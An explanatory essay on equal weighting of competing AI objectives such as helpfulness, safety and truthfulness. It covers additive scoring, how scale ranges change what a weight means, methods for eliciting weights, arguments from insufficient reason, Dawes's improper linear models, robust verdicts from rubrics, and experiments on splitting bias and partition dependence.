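# Equal weighting as a default when people set trade-offs among competing AI objectives

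## What a weight means and how weights are obtained

Developers usually want an AI system to meet several objectives at once. They want its answers to be helpful, true and safe, and they may also care about fairness, brevity or cost. When two objectives conflict, somebody has to decide how much a gain on one counts against a gain on the other. Weights are the numbers that express this decision. They sum to one, so equal weighting gives each of K objectives a weight of 1/K, such as a half each for two objectives or a third each for three. When researchers ask people to set weights, the answers are often close to equal. Some of those answers may be well reasoned, but others may come from equalizing bias, the tendency to give objectives more nearly equal weights than one's own preferences warrant.

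Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how much of a common painkiller to take. Response A gives a full schedule up to the maximum daily dose. Response B gives a low starting dose and tells the user to call a pharmacist before taking more. Raters score both responses from 0 to 1. A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while B gets 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. People can accept all four scores and still disagree about which response is better, because the scores don't measure how much helpfulness is worth giving up for more safety.

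The figures are invented, but researchers do collect judgements in this form. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had more than 70 crowdworkers rank AI responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They illustrate how far the two can diverge with a request for a way to make methamphetamine, where an accurate step-by-step answer is helpful as an answer and extremely harmful. *SHARD* (2026), on a method for training models to be both safe and helpful, reports a small check of the same kind, in which three annotators per prompt picked the more helpful response and, independently, the more harmless one. When each response is better on at least one objective, the comparison is a conflict, and something beyond the scores has to decide it.

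### The additive model

The usual way to decide it is the additive model, in which each objective's score is multiplied by its weight and the products are summed:

$$\text{total score} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 and B scores 0.65, so A wins. If the weight of safety rises to 0.6, A falls to 0.66 and B rises to 0.68. B wins whenever safety's weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A rater who cares only a little more about safety than about helpfulness could choose a weight above or below that threshold.

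In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response. One answer to a question about getting to campus names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. Each passes the two criteria that the other fails. If the criteria the longer answer passes have weights of 0.35 each and the other two have weights of 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The rubric permits both sets of weights, so it supports neither winner. Pan and colleagues consider equal weights a legitimate way to complete the rubric, provided the evaluator declares them as an added premise. Here equal weights give a tie at 0.5 each, and they point out that a tie in the model does not show that the human evaluator is indifferent.

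A weight in this model is best read relative to the other weights, because their ratio determines how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this a value trade-off. With weights of one half each, a loss of 0.1 in safety requires a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness to offset it. With 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on helpfulness, the same loss requires a gain of 0.3.

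People who assign weights do not always mean them as exchange rates. Rezaei (2026) notes in *Best-Worst Method* that in some settings weights are better read as shares of a resource or as voting power. For example, someone may give three objectives a third each because they think each one should be represented. If an engineer then puts those weights into the additive model, they become exchange rates that the respondent may never have considered.

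The model also requires that the rate at which a person trades one objective for another not depend on the level of a third. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the UK civil service's Government Analysis Function identifies a practical sign of a problem, which is that stakeholders hesitate to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. This could easily happen with AI responses. A rater might give up some brevity for extra detail in a recipe but refuse that trade when the detail makes a dangerous answer more usable. Fixed weights, equal or unequal, cannot properly represent that rater's preferences.

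### Why a weight needs a range

In the painkiller example, safety scores across the whole collection of responses might range only from 0.4 to 0.9. An analyst who wants every objective to use its full scale might stretch that range so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. A's safety score then drops from 0.5 to 0.2, while B's stays at 0.8. The responses haven't changed, but with equal weights A now scores 0.55 and B scores 0.65, so B now wins.

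The stretching doubled every difference in safety, and therefore safety's influence. To keep the original preference, the analyst has to halve safety's weight, from 0.5 to 0.25, and then rescale both weights to sum to one. This gives 2/3 for helpfulness and 1/3 for safety, and A wins again, by 0.67 to 0.60. Equal weights on the old scales therefore express the same preference as weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the new ones.

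Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the general rule for adjusting weights on linear scales, which is to multiply the old weight by r/R, the new range divided by the old, and then normalise. His example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the $200 gap is stretched over the whole 0–10 scale, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points out of 10, although it is worst or joint worst on everything else. Once Monat adjusts for range, the weight of price drops to 0.179 and the most expensive car wins.

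The UK government, in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), tells analysts not to derive weights from importance alone. Safety is a standard example of why. A family buying a car may consider safety very important, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should carry little weight in choosing among them. An importance weight reflects how much an objective matters in general, while a swing weight reflects how much the step from worst to best on this list matters. In AI evaluation, the two could differ greatly. If every candidate response has already passed a safety filter, safety can be the most important objective in general and still deserve a small weight in choosing among those responses.

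People adjust their weights too little when attribute ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and measured subjects' adjustments on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment the theory requires. Monat puts the average at 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared ways of asking for weights. Monat reports index values of 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing questions and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

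Official British guidance and Monat disagree about what to do next. The guidance recommends asking about swings. Monat thinks people have stable importance weights that they are reluctant to change, so he would leave those alone and adjust the scales instead, using end points drawn from the person's whole experience rather than from the options at hand. Under either approach, someone has to say what the bottom and top of each scale stand for before the weights can be interpreted, and "we weighted the objectives equally" doesn't specify that.

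### The questions that produce weights

An elicitation format is the type of question used to obtain a person's weights. Most research on formats concerns decisions about jobs, cars, health care and public spending. No known experiment has randomised the format while raters assigned weights to AI objectives, so any application to AI extrapolates from other decisions.

To compare the formats, imagine a respondent whose weights really are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for truthfulness and 0.2 for helpfulness.

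In direct rating, the analyst asks about each objective in turn, for example "How important is safety, from 0 to 10?" The analyst then rescales the ratings to a common total, as Bottomley and Doyle (2013) describe in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements*. The imagined respondent should answer 10, 6 and 4, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Someone who thinks of all three objectives as important and answers 10, 9 and 8 ends up with weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

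In point allocation, the respondent divides 100 points among the objectives, so every point given to one objective has to come from another. The right answer is 50, 30 and 20.

SMART, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique, begins with a ranking. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, asked people to rank by importance the change from worst to best level on each attribute, give the least important change 10 points, and then decide how many points to give the others in comparison. The imagined respondent gives 10, 15 and 25 points. Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, tested a similar method called Min10, as well as Max100, which starts by giving the most important item 100 points.

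Swing weighting includes each objective's range in the question: "Imagine a response that is at its worst on every objective. Which objective would you first raise to its best level?" The swing from worst to best on that objective gets 100 points, and the other swings get fewer, here 60 and 40.

A trade-off question doesn't ask for points. The respondent sees two hypothetical responses that differ on only two objectives, and adjusts one score until the two are equally good. Suppose the first response has the best safety score (1) and the worst truthfulness score (0), the second has the best truthfulness score, and the respondent chooses the second's safety score. The imagined respondent, whose weights are 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for truthfulness, chooses 0.4, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1. The analyst, who doesn't know the weights, puts the 0.4 into the same equation and solves for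 their ratio.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), respondents compare objectives in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other, using whole numbers from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The analyst then computes weights from the full table of ratios, usually as its principal eigenvector. The scale is coarse near equality because the smallest step away from equal is 2 to 1, which gives two objectives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The imagined respondent's true ratios (1.67, 2.5 and 1.5) are not on the scale, and rounding them up to 2, 3 and 2 gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also used a "balanced" version of the scale, whose first step is 1.22, or weights of about 0.55 and 0.45.

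Rezaei's best-worst method uses the same 1–9 scale with fewer comparisons. The respondent names the most and least important objectives, then rates how strongly they prefer the most important one to each of the others, and each of the others to the least important. The resulting weights minimize the largest mismatch with the stated ratios. The same three answers (2, 3 and 2) give weights of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17.

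In conjoint analysis and the related discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between two complete options, each described by its levels on all the objectives, without being asked how important any objective is. A statistical model then finds the weights that best account for a series of these choices. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* cites a finding that respondents can manage around 20 such tasks before data quality suffers.

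For five objectives, direct rating takes five answers, the best-worst method takes seven, and the full AHP takes ten. A more basic difference is in what respondents knowingly supply. Direct weight elicitation asks them for weights or importance scores, which gives stated weights, while revealed weights are estimated from their overall ratings or choices. The question format also affects the results. When Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen used five formats to have some 400 people, mostly students, weigh what they wanted from a job, the weight ratios differed between formats. If everyone had precise exchange rates in mind and answered perfectly, the format would make little difference beyond rounding.

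AI researchers have also used these tools. In *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020) proposed using the AHP to ask policy makers how to weigh two measures of fairness against a model's usefulness, with a loan-approval classifier as the example. Before the weighting, policy makers see plots of what 10,000 random settings of the classifier would achieve on all three criteria. The plots show them the ranges, which is consistent with the previous section. But the AHP question is still which criterion is more important, and a policy maker could answer it without looking at the plots.

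### Three sources of equal weights

A survey can report weights of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety for different reasons. Some respondents may have considered trade-offs between the two and concluded that going from worst to best is worth the same on each. Others may have split the total evenly because they found no grounds for ranking them. It is also possible that no respondent holds equal weights. If half of the sample answers 0.8 and 0.2 and the other half answers 0.2 and 0.8, the average weight is 0.5 for each.

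The averaged case is the easiest to detect when individual answers are available, because their histogram has two humps and nothing in the middle. But some formats do not supply individual answers. According to the health-care comparison, direct weighting, the AHP, and SMART combined with swing weighting produce a set of weights for each person, whereas discrete choice experiments and conjoint analysis estimate one set for the whole sample.

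Telling a considered belief in equal weights from a default is harder, because both produce the same number. One test is to look at the person's choices. Someone who holds equal weights on the original scales should prefer response A in the painkiller example, and should switch to B once A's helpfulness drops below 0.8. Someone who merely split the total has no particular reason to switch at that point. Another test is to change the ranges. When the range of safety halves, considered equal weights should become 2/3 and 1/3, while default weights should stay equal. Trade-off questions would suit this second test better than direct importance questions, because almost nobody adjusts for range when asked about importance directly, whatever their weights.

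An analyst can also redraw the list, for example by splitting safety into physical safety and privacy. A respondent who gave safety and helpfulness half the weight each after consideration will divide safety's half between its two parts and leave helpfulness at a half. A respondent who defaults to 1/K will give each of the three items a third, which raises safety's total weight from a half to two thirds. The second respondent's answer shows partition dependence, meaning that it depends on how the objectives are divided into a list.

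Consistency is a much less useful sign of careful thought here, though analysts often treat it as one. In the job experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked for more trade-off comparisons than they needed, so that contradictions would show. Of 373 people, 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had said that all the attributes were equally important. Some may have meant it, but answering "equal" every time is also the easiest way to avoid contradictions.

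A person with no grounds for ranking the objectives may have no better answer than the default of equal weights. The tests above can establish whether the weights reflect an exchange rate the person would endorse.

### Measuring closeness to equality

The simplest measure of how close weights are to equal is their spread, which can be the difference or the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the difference is 0.3 and the ratio is 2.5. Equal weights have a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Both figures ignore the weights in between, and the ratio tends to grow with the length of the list. In the job experiment, the average maximum ratio under direct weighting was 2.25 for people with two attributes and 3.93 for people with five, so spreads are comparable only between lists of the same length.

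Entropy, $H = -\sum w_i \ln w_i$, uses all the weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when they are equal. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which sum to 1.030. The maximum for three objectives is 1.099, so the ratio is 0.94, where 1 means exactly equal. That seems closer to equality than the 2.5 to 1 ratio between the largest and smallest weights does. Entropy falls slowly as weights become less equal, and even (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.73, so it is safer to report it together with the spread.

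Correlation, a common way to compare two sets of weights, does not detect flatness. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen give the example of (0.03, 0.27, 0.70) and (0.31, 0.33, 0.36), whose correlation is practically 1. Their relative entropies are 0.64 and 0.998. Researchers could therefore report near-perfect agreement between two formats even if one of them removed nearly all the differences between the weights.

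Both measures depend on the ranges of the scales. In the painkiller example, the weights (1/2, 1/2) have a relative entropy of 1. After the safety scale was stretched, the same preference gives (2/3, 1/3), which has a relative entropy of 0.92. Comparing the flatness of two sets of weights therefore makes sense only if both use the same scales, but direct importance questions often leave respondents to imagine the scales themselves.

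## Theory: when equal weights are justified

The best-known argument for equal weights borrows the principle of insufficient reason from probability theory. Under this principle, which underlies Laplace's definition of probability, a person with no evidence for any one possibility over the others should consider them all equally probable. For example, each face of an unfamiliar die gets a probability of 1/6. By the same reasoning, someone with no grounds for weighting safety above helpfulness, or the reverse, should give each a weight of one half.

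The argument needs another step because weights aren't probabilities. Suppose a developer wants to use the weights that its users would endorse, but has no idea what those are. The developer can assign probabilities to the possible weights. For two objectives, the possible weights form a line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For three, they form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one objective. If every point is equally likely, each objective has the same average weight, because nothing distinguishes the objectives. The averages sum to one, so with K objectives each is 1/K.

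The additive model is linear in the weights, so a response's average total over all possible weights equals its total at the average weights. In the painkiller example, A leads B by 0.4 − 0.7*s*, where *s* is the weight of safety. That lead averages 0.05 over all values of *s* from 0 to 1, which is also the lead at *s* = 0.5. A developer who wants the highest expected total can therefore use equal weights.

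Another formal version relies on entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal, on the reasoning that any less even choice would assume information the analyst doesn't have. This version also handles some kinds of partial knowledge. If there are three objectives and the analyst knows only that safety's weight is at least 0.5, maximizing entropy gives safety 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each.

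The result depends on which quantity the developer spreads probability over. Suppose the ratio of safety's weight to helpfulness's is between 1/3 and 3. Spreading probability evenly over that ratio gives a 3/4 chance that safety counts for more, but spreading it evenly over the inverted ratio gives a 1/4 chance. One reasonable solution is to require that the two objectives be treated alike. Spreading probability evenly over the weights themselves, from 0.25 to 0.75, meets that requirement and restores the even chance. But the requirement doesn't help when it is unclear which objectives should be listed.

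### Splitting an objective

If a developer with two objectives splits one of them, safety, into physical safety and privacy, equal weighting raises safety's total weight from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about what users want.

Splitting safety in two can change the winner. Before the split, painkiller response A beat B by 0.70 to 0.65. If both responses score the same on each part of safety as they did on the whole, A now gets (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63 and B gets (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70. Splitting one of two objectives into *m* parts raises its share of the total weight to *m*/(*m* + 1), so whoever writes the list of objectives can push that share as close to one as they like.

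The formal versions have the same problem because both start from the list of objectives. Maximum entropy gives each of three items a weight of one third. If all sets of three weights that sum to one are equally likely, there is a 3/4 chance that the two parts of safety together outweigh helpfulness, compared with 1/2 when safety was a single item. Splitting safety in two therefore makes a developer fairly confident that it matters more than helpfulness, even though the developer claims to know nothing new.

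The same trouble arises with dice. Someone could describe a roll as "six or not six" and conclude that a six has a probability of a half. The faces of a die are physically alike, which justifies listing all six, but objectives have no comparable symmetry. A developer could set weights for broad headings first and then divide each heading's share among its parts, so that later splits wouldn't change the heading's total weight. But someone still has to choose the headings, and could choose "helpfulness" and "safety" or "usefulness", "harm to the user" and "harm to others". Insufficient reason therefore supports equal weights only relative to a list that somebody can defend on other grounds. The choice of scales needs the same kind of defence, since stretching the safety scale turned weights of (1/2, 1/2) into (2/3, 1/3) without any change of preference.

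### What a ranking adds

Complete ignorance is probably rare. Many people who can't say how much more safety matters than helpfulness can still say that it matters more. Suppose a respondent ranks the swing from worst to best on safety first, truthfulness second and helpfulness third. Only a sixth of the triangle of possible weights respects that order. This sixth is itself a triangle, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the mean of the corners is its centre:

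$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = 0.611, \quad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = 0.278, \quad w_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac13 = 0.111$$

These are the rank-order centroid weights. With K objectives, the one in place *k* gets

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=k}^{K}\frac{1}{i}$$

*SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) presents a simplified version of SMART that needs only a ranking of the objectives to produce weights. With two objectives, the higher-ranked one gets a weight of 0.75 and the other gets 0.25.

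Replacing equal weights with centroid weights based only on a ranking raises the ratio of largest to smallest weight from 1 to 5.5. For a respondent whose real weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that overshoots the true ratio of 2.5, although each centroid weight is still closer to the real one than a third is. A milder scheme, rank weighting, assigns 3, 2 and 1 points and normalises them to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which would suit this respondent better.

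Once the three objectives are ranked, the two formal versions of insufficient reason give different weights. The centroid is the average of all the weights the ranking allows. Maximum entropy still gives each objective a third, because equal weights don't strictly violate the ranking (no objective has less weight than one ranked below it). The ranking therefore has no effect on the weights if an analyst relies on entropy alone.

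Weights derived from rankings also depend on how objectives are split. Someone whose real weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness ranks safety first, so the rank-order centroid method gives safety 0.75. If safety is split into two parts with real weights of 0.3 each, helpfulness ranks first and gets 0.611, while the two parts of safety get a total of 0.389.

### Equal weights as robust predictors

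Another defence of equal weights is that the exact weights often make little difference, so equal ones will do. This argument does not depend on ignorance.

The evidence comes from psychologists trying to predict things like grades and diagnoses. Dawes argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that linear models with random weights outperform human judges. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he presented five comparisons that he and Corrigan had published in 1974. In one, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average. Models with random weights of the right sign reached 0.51, a regression tested on fresh data 0.57, and equal weights 0.60. Equal weights beat the average judge in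 all five comparisons, and beat the regression tested on fresh data in three of the four for which Dawes gives a figure.

Equal weights can predict well partly because they aren't fitted to data, so they can't pick up its noise. Dawes estimates that a regression may need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones on new cases.

The rest is mathematics. Wilks proved in 1938 that when there are enough positively correlated predictors, almost any weights produce the same predictions. Einhorn and Hogarth worked out in 1975 how badly equal weights can do. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, restates their bound for K objectives that all correlate with one another at ρ. The squared correlation between the equal-weight total and the true one is at least

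$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

If three objectives have pairwise correlations of ρ = 0.5, the total with equal weights and the total with the true weights correlate at 0.82 or more, even when all the true weight is on one objective.

The best-known version is by Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*. He considered K uncorrelated predictors whose correct coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, replaced every coefficient with 0.5, and calculated an expected loss of K/96 of the variance. The correct figure is K/48, since the squared error for each coefficient averages (1/4)²/3 = 1/48. His integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution. For three predictors, the loss is about 6 percent, not 3, which is still modest, so the error doesn't overturn his conclusion.

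The implications for AI objectives are less clear. Someone who predicts grades can eventually compare the predictions with the grades. Weights on objectives cannot be checked against an outcome in this way, because they define what counts as a better response. Equal weights might still be harmless if the equal-weight total ranks responses in nearly the same order as the total a person has in mind. That depends on how the objectives correlate. Wainer lists positive correlation among the conditions for the result, and Dawes limits his claim to predictors that are not negatively correlated.

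### When objectives compete

Let *h* and *s* be the helpfulness and safety scores of a set of responses, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of ρ. A person who gives helpfulness a weight of *w* has a total score of

$$T = wh + (1-w)s = \frac{h+s}{2} + \left(w - \tfrac12\right)(h - s)$$

The first part is the equal-weight total, and the second part is everything that equal weighting leaves out. Because *h* and *s* have the same variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so the variances of the two parts add up. They are (1 + ρ)/2 and 2(*w* − 1/2)²(1 − ρ). The squared correlation between the two totals is the share that belongs to the first part:

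$$r^2 = \frac{(1+\rho)/2}{(1+\rho)/2 + 2\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2(1-\rho)}$$

McClelland gives an equivalent formula. For a person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives these results:

| Correlation between the objectives | Correlation between the (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) totals | Share of variance that equal weights account for |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 74% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 48% |
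| −0.9 | 0.36 | 13% |

When scores on two objectives rise and fall together, most of the variation is in their sum, which equal weights capture. If one score tends to rise as the other falls, the sum hardly varies, and responses differ mainly in the gap between the two scores.

McClelland thinks that negative correlations between objectives are normal in decisions, for two reasons. First, people often have to give up one good thing to get another, as when a faster way to work costs more. Second, people don't need weights to reject an option that is worse than another on every objective. With two objectives, the options that remain rank in exactly opposite orders on the two, even if the objectives correlate positively across all the options. When McClelland simulated such options for trade-offs of varying severity, the correlations ranged from about −0.7 to −1. Stillwell and Edwards, in a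 report for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, raise the same difficulty for Wainer's theorem.

Helpfulness and safety may well correlate positively across a large collection of AI responses if many of them are poor in every way. But the choice of weights doesn't affect comparisons with those poor responses. It matters only when one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Two sets of weights could therefore produce highly correlated total scores across the whole collection and still disagree about a large share of these conflicts.

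Correlation overstates the harm from wrong weights in one respect, since a person who has to choose needs only one good option, not a correct ranking of them all. McClelland therefore calculates what share of the best available total a person gets when choosing with the wrong weights. Suppose the undominated options lie on a quarter circle, which is a moderate trade-off, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option is (0.95, 0.32), with a weighted total of 0.79. A person using equal weights would choose (0.71, 0.71), which totals 0.71 under the true weights, or 90 percent of the best. Reversing the weights by mistake would lose 40 percent. Under severe trade-offs, equal weights can lose much more, up to 47 percent in his calculations.

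Dawes and McClelland draw different lessons from the same case. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition, and policymakers could not agree on how to weigh a bullet's ability to stop someone from returning fire against the injuries it causes. Two advisers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested equal weights, and the city accepted the bullet that scored highest. Dawes counts this as a success because the new bullet was better than the old one on both objectives, but that would be true under any weights. McClelland found that whatever weights are put on these two objectives, the best bullet is always one of the same three out of 80, and that the equal-weight choice is best only if the weight on stopping effectiveness is between 0.33 and 0.54. For someone who gives stopping effectiveness a weight of 0.7, the equal-weight choice achieves just 65 percent of the best available total. Choosing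 with rank weights, 2/3 for the more important objective and 1/3 for the other, achieves at least 88 percent for everyone, provided that the ranking is right. So when objectives compete, it seems well worth asking people which one matters more.

### Withholding a verdict

All of these methods end with a single set of weights. An evaluator can instead keep every set that the instructions allow, and name a winner only if they all agree. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński developed this idea in 2008 as part of robust ordinal regression, a method that works with all the scoring functions consistent with what a person has said. Pan and colleagues apply it to rubrics for AI responses. They call the permitted weights the admissible set, *W*, and calculate the smallest and largest lead that response A could have over response B:

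$$\left[\min_{w \in W} w \cdot x,\ \max_{w \in W} w \cdot x\right]$$

Here *x* lists A's score minus B's on each criterion. A wins if the whole interval is above zero, and B wins if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise the evaluator does not pick a winner.

In the travel-planning example, A passes the first two criteria and B the other two, so *x* is (+1, +1, −1, −1). One set of weights favored A by 0.70 to 0.30, the opposite set favored B by the same margin, and the rubric also allows any weights in between. A's lead can therefore be anything from −0.40 to +0.40, so there is no verdict. If the evaluator also requires the first two criteria together to carry at least 0.55 of the weight, A's lead ranges from +0.10 to +0.40, and A wins under every remaining set of weights.

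Narrowing the set of admissible weights can settle more comparisons but never reverses one that is already settled. So if equal weights are admissible, using them gives the same result as the full set wherever all the admissible weights give the same result. The only difference is that equal weights also settle comparisons that the evaluator would otherwise leave open.

The most cautious option is to admit all positive weights. One response then wins only if it is better on some objective and worse on none (the strict Pareto rule), so neither wins when the objectives conflict. The weights must be positive because a zero weight on the only objective where the responses differ would turn a clear win into a tie.

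In the painkiller example, the winner depends on the weighting method. Suppose a developer knows only that safety ranks above helpfulness. Under equal weights, A wins by 0.70 to 0.65, but under centroid weights of 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for helpfulness, B wins by 0.725 to 0.60. The admissible weights for safety run from 0.5 to 1, and the winner changes at 4/7, so an evaluator who requires the same winner under every admissible weight can't choose between A and B.

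One objection to declining to choose is that some uses need a winner. A chat service has to show the user something, and a training method that learns from preferred responses needs one labelled as preferred. If the evaluator doesn't choose, something else will decide, perhaps a coin toss or the order in which the responses arrived, and it's hard to see why that would be better than equal weights. But if equal weights are used, the declaration that Pan and colleagues ask for should cover the list of criteria as well as their weights. With pass/fail criteria, equal weighting picks the response that passes more of them, so a criterion that is split in two counts twice.

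Pan and colleagues also measured how often verdicts based on such premises contradict people's own choices, using HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare AI systems on four criteria and name an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78 percent of 30,425 comparisons and, when the person had also named a winner, contradicted that choice 0.9 percent of the time. Requiring each weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40 decided another 756 comparisons, with 3.9 percent disagreement. Equal weights, used wherever they produced a lead, decided 88 percent of all comparisons. Based on the paper's error counts, the verdicts that equal weights added to those of the Pareto rule contradicted the person's choice about 11 percent of the time. That isn't bad for a default when criteria conflict, but people who have already settled on a winner may mark the criteria to match, which would make almost any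 sensible rule look more accurate.

The evaluator could also ask for a few choices and work out which weights fit them, as robust ordinal regression does. Pan and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a set of human judgements about AI responses, using up to four earlier conflicts from each of 80 raters. For 78 of the raters, they found weights that fit the choices. Applying the admissible weights to 4,847 later comparisons settled only 110 more than the strict Pareto rule did. The rater had a preference in 106 of those 110, and the verdict went against it in 16. A few choices therefore seem to leave most conflicts unresolved.

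## Experiments on why people drift towards equal weights

If the list of objectives is sensible, someone who knows nothing about how they compare can defend weighting them equally. Most survey respondents know something, though, and researchers have looked for signs that their weights are still too even. A person's true weights can't be observed directly, so researchers usually change something that shouldn't matter, such as how the list divides the objectives, and check whether the answers change.

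### Longer lists attract more weight

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effect of Splitting Attributes in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked subjects to weight the attributes in value trees, which are diagrams that break objectives down into measurable attributes. Every tree had three objectives, with three to six attributes under them in total. The more detailed parts of a tree got significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derived the weights from overall judgements.

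In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed five experiments on this effect, known as splitting bias. All five found that split and unsplit objectives received different weights. They also note that subjects in the 1988 experiment did not spread their weights evenly, and that the ratio of largest to smallest weight grew with the number of attributes. So if there is an equalizing bias, it pulls weights towards 1/K but leaves some room for preferences.

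Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998) that many of these findings rest on group averages, which tend towards even weights and don't describe individuals.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives an example with two objectives, A with two attributes and B with four. On average, subjects gave B a weight of 0.47 when they compared it directly with A, but B's four attributes totalled 0.64 when subjects weighted all six attributes at once. One of these subjects barely changed, giving B 0.77 the first way and 0.79 the second. The averages show that some subjects' weights shifted, but not how many. The data come from an experiment that Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) report in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*. They found that dividing an attribute could lower the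 weight an individual gave it as well as raise it.

### Probabilities, savings and candy

People also drift towards equal shares when they divide up other totals. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people who assign probabilities to a list of events lean towards giving each listed event the same probability. In a forecast for a building project, splitting "late" into "up to a month late" and "more than a month late" should therefore raise the total probability people give to lateness.

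Benartzi and Thaler reported in 2001 that some savers divide their retirement contributions evenly among the funds in their pension plan. An even split puts 80 percent of the money into stocks if the plan has four stock funds and one bond fund, but 20 percent if it has one stock fund and four bond funds.

In 2006, Huberman and Jiang examined records from American workplace pension plans and found a weaker effect of the menu of funds. Savers tended to split their money evenly among the funds they had picked, but the share they put into stocks did not depend much on the share of stock funds on offer. Someone who divides money equally among three of twenty funds gives the other seventeen nothing, whereas a survey that requires some weight on every objective doesn't let respondents leave any out.

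Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found in four studies that the way options were grouped influenced what participants did with them, an effect called partition dependence. Participants allocated money to beneficiaries, spread consumption experiences over future time periods, and chose from menus.

The fourth study's result has not held up well. Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated its set-up, in which people choose from varieties of candy distributed across bowls. In three experiments with 300 participants, they found no clear evidence that the grouping affected choices. They don't dispute that partition dependence exists, but putting options into separate containers doesn't seem to be enough to produce it reliably.

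### An even split, then too little adjustment

The usual explanation is that people anchor on an even split and adjust too little. A respondent who has to divide a total among K items starts with 1/K for each. The respondent then moves the weights towards their own preferences but stops too soon. Fox and Clemen put this forward as a conjecture about probabilities. It can be written as:

$$\text{reported weight} = (1-a) \times \text{own weight} + \frac{a}{K}$$

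Here *a* is the share of the answer that still comes from the starting point. At *a* = 0 people report their own weights, and at *a* = 1 they report 1/K. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a model of the same form for probabilities, which adds a person's support for an event to a term for prior belief.

Suppose a respondent's own weights are 0.6 for safety, 0.3 for truthfulness and 0.1 for helpfulness, and *a* is 0.5. Halving these weights gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Adding 0.5/3, or about 0.167, to each gives the weights the respondent reports, which are 0.467, 0.317 and 0.217. The two sets of weights have the same order and correlate perfectly, but their exchange rates differ. Under their own weights, the respondent would need a gain of 0.6 in helpfulness to make up for a loss of 0.1 in safety, while a gain of about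 0.22 is enough under the reported weights.

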